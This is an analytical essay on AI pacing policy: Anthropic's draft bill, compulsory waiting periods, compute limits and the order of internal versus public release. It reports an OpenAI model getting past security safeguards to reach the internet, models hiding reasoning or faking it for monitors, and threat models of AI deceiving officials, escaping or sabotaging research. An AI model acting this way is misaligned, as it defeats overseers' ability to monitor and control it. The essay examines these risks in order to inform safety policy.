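Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, so the least demanding might win the most business. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The objection has some force, but a court that had found an imminent risk of mass death would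 be very unlikely to ignore that harm.

Anthropic's experience in June makes its preference for a court understandable. The government shut down Fable 5 with a letter that contained no specific finding, and a judge would have demanded one. Courts can also act quickly, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases. The larger obstacle is what the department would have to prove. On the evidence Anthropic has described, the way around Fable 5's safeguards would almost certainly not have met the legal standard, and the model would have stayed on sale. Whether that would have been the right result depends on how far one trusts Anthropic's account.

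This draft and the FRONTIER Act both use the standard "imminent", which is hard to meet before a release. A new model may be dangerous because somebody could misuse it in six months, but by the time a particular attack is imminent, people may already have the model.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Both proposals would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would give the Commerce Department no power to set or update safety standards. After criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

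No U.S. law in force sets a minimum period between the end of testing and internal use or release. The EU comes closest, because its Code calls for developers to assess a model before release and treats 20 business days as suitable for most outside evaluations. The table shows when each regime or proposal would create time to decide.

| Regime | Before internal use | Before release | Reports afterwards |
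|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only the company's own review, if use is "extensive" | Company's own review; public report can come the same day | Internal risks, normally every three months; incidents |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only the company's own review, if use is "extensive" | Company's own review; public report can come the same day | Internal risks every three months; incidents |
| EU Act and Code | Disputed; Code signatories promise to judge the risks first | Yes, for risk assessment and outside testing | Incidents |
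| White House accord | Only if the company's board intervenes | Only if the company's board intervenes | None to the government |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Only by emergency order | Only by emergency order; public report can come the same day | Internal risks; incidents |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No | Yes, through federal testing | Information on request |
| Anthropic's draft | Only by court order, if "use" includes internal use | Only by court order | Imminent risks, from evaluators within 72 hours |

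## Would a compulsory waiting period give people time to decide?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a law that would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

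Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. A ban on all use of AI in AI development would go too far, because companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period would let that work continue but temporarily keep each new model out of it.

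As a smaller first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September in response to an incident. One of its internal models had got around security safeguards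 and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

### What a company could still do during the wait

Anthropic's trial restricts only the use of the new model for capability research. During the 14 days, staff may still test the model, use it for safety research or ordinary office work, and sell it to customers. They may also continue capability research with the previous model.

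A rule based on a project's purpose is hard to apply when the project serves several purposes. Faster software for the company's chips makes the product cheaper to operate and also speeds up the next training run. A researcher who asks the new model for a better way to detect deception may get an idea that also improves training. Anthropic's wording covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so someone has to judge what each project is for.

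annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids most of these judgements with a stricter design, published 19 days before Amodei's essay. During the wait, staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to find.

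The stricter design would produce less evidence from ordinary staff use than Anthropic's looser rule. Such use revealed Claude Mythos Preview's recklessness, and safety testers can imitate only some of it. But under the looser rule, a reckless model would be free to act on the company's network in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of a wait

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the old one. Suppose the next model needs $W$ units of research. Researchers complete $s_{\text{old}}$ units a day with the previous model and $s_{\text{new}}$ with the new one. Without a wait, the work takes $W/s_{\text{new}}$ days. With a wait of $L$ days, they complete $L\,s_{\text{old}}$ units during the wait and the rest at the higher speed, so the work takes

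$$L+\frac{W-L\,s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}=\frac{W}{s_{\text{new}}}+L\left(1-\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

The last term is the loss caused by the wait. It holds as long as researchers don't finish the next model before the wait ends.

If a new model speeds up research by 20%, a 60-day wait delays research by 10 days. The delay is 30 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. So the rule has little effect on small improvements and mainly slows large jumps, which are the ones people would most want time to examine.

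A longer example shows how the lost time adds up. Each model needs 120 units of work, the company starts at one unit a day, and every new model doubles the speed of research. The table gives the day on which the company finishes each model.

| Model | No waits | 14-day waits | 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 |
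| Fifth | 232.5 | 260.5 | 330 |

The company finishes the third model on day 210 without waits and on day 270 with 60-day waits, so each of the two earlier waits delays it by 30 days. The simple formula no longer applies after that, because the company finishes the fourth model on day 300, while the third is still waiting. The third wait therefore adds only 15 days to the delay.

Without waits, the time between models halves with each new model, so the company would finish every later model before day 240, however many there were. Real development couldn't speed up like this, because training runs and experiments take time no matter who designs them. But the example helps explain why Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. With 60-day waits, no model can contribute to research until it is at least 60 days old, so the process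 can't speed up without limit within days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation to estimate the time gained from the 14-day trial. He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He knows the second assumption is generous. If research continues at half speed during the waits, the gain is at most 42 days.

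### What the forecasts say

Two groups have estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The model simulates a takeoff, a period in which AI does more and more of the research and progress speeds up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything.

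| Milestone | Delay from 14-day waits | Delay from longer waits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are longer for later milestones because a company goes through more models to reach them. Longer waits also seem to add a little less delay per day of waiting. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day one, but in Gould and Bostock's results it produces only 3.4 times the delay. The ratio for the fifth model in the invented example is similar, at about 3.5. Gould and Bostock attribute this to researchers continuing to use the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

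The close match between the two sets of results is weak evidence that either is right, since both come from the same model. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. He also assumes, generously in his view, that the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to occasional big releases, companies could use many of the improvements immediately. The estimates also depend on AI having a large effect on research. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, makes this plausible, but nobody has tested the later parts of the forecast.

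Even taken at face value, the results fall well short of what Amodei has said he hopes for. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. If the time gained grew in proportion to the waits, gaining a full year would require waits of nearly six months each, and probably longer because returns fall as waits lengthen. The AI Futures Project has suggested a still longer wait, with only models at least nine months old available for AI research.

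The pretraining delay achieves even less by this measure. According to Lifland, postponing one run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods. Amodei calls the delay "substantial", since US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose its place in the market in six weeks even if the date of a distant milestone barely changes. The delay also gives Anthropic six weeks to improve its security before it has new weights to protect, which a forecast of capabilities doesn't take into account.

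### How much of the wait is left for a decision

A small delay to superintelligence doesn't make the waiting period useless for decisions about individual models. Researchers may lose only 30 days to a 60-day wait, but for all 60 days people know that the new model isn't yet working on its successor. If usable test results arrive $\tau$ days after the end of training, and the company starts that work as soon as the wait ends, the decision window is

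$$W_{\text{research}}=L-\tau$$

The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for outside evaluations, which is 28 calendar days. If testing starts when training ends and takes that long, a 60-day wait leaves 32 days for a decision and a 90-day wait leaves 62. Anthropic's 14 days would end two weeks before the results came in. The trial therefore works only if the tests are quick, or if they start before training is finished and use a late checkpoint.

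The dates for Mythos Preview support the same conclusion. Staff got the model on February 24, 2026. A 14-day wait starting then would have ended on March 10, and a 60-day wait on April 25. Anthropic learned how reckless the model could be sometime before April 7, so the 60-day wait would have covered that discovery, but the 14-day wait might have ended before it.

A compulsory waiting period would leave the other windows unchanged. Under Anthropic's version, staff can use the model for everything except capability research from the first day, and agents could still break out of an insecure sandbox. A thief can copy the weights at any time during the wait. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during safety testing, which both Anthropic's version and annawang's allow.

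Someone also needs the power to block a model. A fixed waiting period ends automatically, so if nobody acts, the company can start using the model on day 61 whatever the tests have found. Amodei proposes separate powers for this. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

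Officials might also have several models to consider at once. In the invented example, the third and fourth models are both waiting between days 300 and 330, while the company works on a fifth. An agency that needs a month to decide would soon fall behind, and might then be able to keep up only by lengthening the waits, which Amodei would allow.

### Which models would have to wait, and who would check?

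"Significantly greater capabilities" needs a definition that a company can't easily get around. Suppose a model has to wait if it is at least 10% better, on some agreed measure, than the model before it. A company that improves its model by 9% at a time would never have to wait, though after ten steps the model would be more than twice as good. To prevent this, annawang's design compares every checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would pay a penalty, and weak models would be exempt altogether.

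"Frontier" in Anthropic's trial can also be read two ways. It could mean the best model from any company, which would let Anthropic skip the wait whenever a rival was ahead, even for a model far better than its own previous one. It could also mean Anthropic's own best model, in which case every substantial improvement would have to wait. The second reading makes much more sense, because the danger of a model working on its successor doesn't depend on how good other companies' models are.

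A waiting period also needs a start date. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers often give their staff checkpoints from before then, and training may never clearly end. annawang would have the developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one whose hash the company had filed, without holding the weights.

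The developer could file checkpoints throughout training. If it filed one every week under a 60-day rule, its staff could always use a checkpoint 60 to 67 days old. Training could continue in the meantime, since annawang doesn't count a model's own further training as internal use. She rejected the alternative of stopping training until each checkpoint had completed its wait, because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep improving their methods during the stoppage, which would make the next jump larger.

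A hash confirms which model is running but not what it is doing. Under a rule that allows only safety testing, the auditor could check who had access, and access by anyone outside the testing team would be an obvious violation. Under Anthropic's rule, the auditor would have to read records of the work itself, and a company where most staff use the model would produce an enormous number of records. Under either rule, the model could still be used indirectly. For instance, it could write thousands of examples for a safety project, and another team could later train on them.

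Amodei relies on evaluators inside the companies to solve this, and calls embedding them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. METR's six staff at Anthropic could plausibly spot a research team using the wrong model, but they can't follow every project. Other developers either have no such evaluators or give them narrower access.

The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. A 60-day wait would be absurd if one model were doing damage and the company had just trained another that could stop it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision.

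### Limiting computing power instead

Lifland thinks waiting periods are promising but prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit slows research every day, whichever model the researchers are using. If it halved the speed of research in the invented example, the third model would arrive 210 days later, on day 420 instead of day 210, whereas the 60-day waits delayed it by only 60 days.

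A limit on computing wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a model was significantly better than the last, and chips are easier to count than ideas. However, the same chips can run experiments and serve customers, so inspectors would have to find out how a company divided its computing power. The limit would also need tightening over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips, and in the example one new model is enough to cancel out the halving.

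Under a limit on computing, though, a model could start working on its successor as soon as it was ready, only more slowly, so people wouldn't be guaranteed time to decide about that model first. A limit mainly gains calendar time for society, laws and safety research, while a waiting period gains less of that but guarantees some time with each new model. A law could easily include both.

As another addition, Amodei's essay favours blocking the training or deployment of models above certain ability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In principle, this could hold a model back for as long as necessary. Lifland objects to relying on it for now, largely because of his doubts about risk assessment. If nobody can reliably tell whether the safeguards are good enough, a company under commercial pressure will tend to conclude that they are. A fixed waiting period or a limit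 on computing power is cruder but leaves less room for dispute.

### Rivals at home and abroad

A company that waits alone loses time while its rivals carry on. If each new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose about seven days per model under its 14-day trial and 30 days under a 60-day rule. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a 30-day loss could easily decide which company leads.

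This probably explains why Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the minimum it recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors, and Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement. Häggström finds the excuse unacceptable. He argues that a company that believes it may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same. Investors didn't seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

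Voluntary appeals for a pause have a poor record. In 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but according to Lawfare no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that he welcomed temporary slowdowns as a first step but wanted pacing that was "predictable, verifiable" and covered the whole frontier. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent harm and should use the extra time to build them.

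A law would put American companies on equal terms with one another but not with Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock's delay of 126 days, a little over four months, would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept to their current pace. They might slow down, because they learn partly from American models and those would arrive later. Leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in 2026, which suggests that the real lead may be near the lower end of Amodei's range or below it.

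Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine slower progress at home with export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down.

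Lifland thinks this is far too optimistic about how much time safety requires. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which a lead of a few months could not cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may still be good to start with domestic rules. A 60-day wait fits both plans as a first step, because it would use up only part of the lead and give companies and inspectors practice in checking that a model isn't being used for research.

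### Should the public get a model before the company's researchers do?

Amodei's proposal never requires a company to release a model. A company could keep a model secret for the full 60 or 90 days, then use it to build the next one and keep that secret too. The internal-public gap, meaning how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, could keep growing.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected public release. The other six gave more complicated answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

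Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competitive advantage and the shortage of computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, more than any ordinary customer would pay for it. Those who expected release pointed to the companies' need for revenue and to possible government intervention. Of the 182 researchers invited, many of those who accepted had worked on the subject, so the small sample is unlikely to be typical. Both groups have been partly right so far, because companies have continued to sell very capable models while Anthropic has kept at least one better model for internal use.

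Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects AI companies' incentives to shift towards keeping models secret. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that as progress speeds up, a three-month gap between internal and public models means a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building classifiers, dealing with lawyers and cloud providers, and teaching the model to design slides. And each release that threatens more jobs could provoke the public or the government. Patel also cites an estimate, from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness, that Anthropic's own staff account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that is right, customers are becoming less important to the company's use of its models,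 though they still pay for much of it.

Patel's remedy is to bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. He would let the company take time to develop safeguards before release, and let the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it for the work its own developer had to postpone. Applied to Anthropic's models in 2026, the rule would have kept Mythos-level models out of AI research until September 7, which is 90 days after Fable 5's launch and 195 days after staff first got Mythos Preview, though Anthropic would have had a strong reason to launch earlier.

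### Why delaying only the public release may backfire

Lifland had already made a related argument in the summer of 2026, in *Beware delaying public deployment*. He is mainly worried that an AI system with the wrong goals, or one serving a small group of people, could take over. Earlier systems working inside the company would probably have built that system and shaped its goals. By the time officials examined it for public release, it might be able to deceive them, win allies or escape. A check on release would therefore come too late, and the time to intervene would be when a model first starts doing AI research.

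Delaying only the public release also has drawbacks. Outsiders learn less about what AI can do and have less time to react, while a few companies and officials have the best models to themselves. Lifland thinks a limited release such as Project Glasswing provides few of the benefits of a full one. He tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. For models close to automating AI research, he would prefer public release first, the same order as Patel's.

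This is a problem for several rules meant to make AI safer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a public report before release but no comparable report before internal use, so a company can postpone some of the work by using a model only internally. Lifland suspects that such laws may do more harm than good, though he is far from confident. That seems too harsh on SB 53, because a transparency report takes much less effort than building safeguards and is unlikely to determine whether a company releases a model. His objection applies more strongly to the government's actions against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which kept the models from the public while most research inside the companies could continue.

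### Misuse, imitation and models too dangerous to release

Giving the public access first exposes more people to misuse. Lifland thinks delaying release is good for reducing misuse over the next few weeks or months, unclear over one to five years, and probably bad in the long run, because gradual releases help society prepare. In the summer he thought that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training. But even without a catastrophe, criminals could have used it to do a lot of damage before software companies fixed the flaws it could find.

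Rivals would benefit too. Lifland says faster AI research elsewhere is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since competitors can use the model in their own work or train on its answers. Patel's refusals would prevent the most direct help but would do less against distillation, which can use ordinary answers about programming or mathematics. A rule that slowed American research by 90 days per model and gave Chinese developers the model at the start of those 90 days could shrink the American lead faster than Amodei's version would.

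On misuse, Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in a laboratory, where it could corrupt the next model's training or leave weaknesses that help it escape. If monitors can't catch a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch a group of agents sabotaging research. This argument is convincing when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour or from poor monitoring, but less convincing when it comes from the users. A perfectly obedient model could be dangerous to sell because some customers would ask it to help them build weapons, but reasonably safe for a few hundred vetted researchers to use.

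AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, agrees with Patel that the lower-stakes use should come first but doubts that a period of public use without incident would prove much about safety in AI research. The doubt is reasonable because customers, unlike the company's researchers, would use the model with classifiers and without access to the training code. Ninety days of public use would reveal many faults, but perhaps not those that appear only when a model can influence its successor.

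The disagreement became more pressing on November 24, 2026, when Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

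Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills doesn't identify the models or describe the tests, so outsiders can't check how severe the problem is. If the sources are right, though, hidden reasoning is the kind of fault that should most worry Patel's opponents, because it makes a model hard to monitor anywhere, including in the research the company would be keeping it for.

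Under Patel's rule, a company that couldn't make such a model safe enough for the public couldn't use it for AI research either. Researchers would have to keep using an older model until the safeguards were ready, which might take a year or never happen. For the most dangerous models, the 90-day wait would become a pause of unknown length, which Patel would presumably consider the right result. The rule would also give companies a reason to launch too early, because the 90 days start only at release and every extra week of safety work would delay the research by a week. The rule would therefore need an independent check before release, and the people doing it would face the same pressure to finish quickly.
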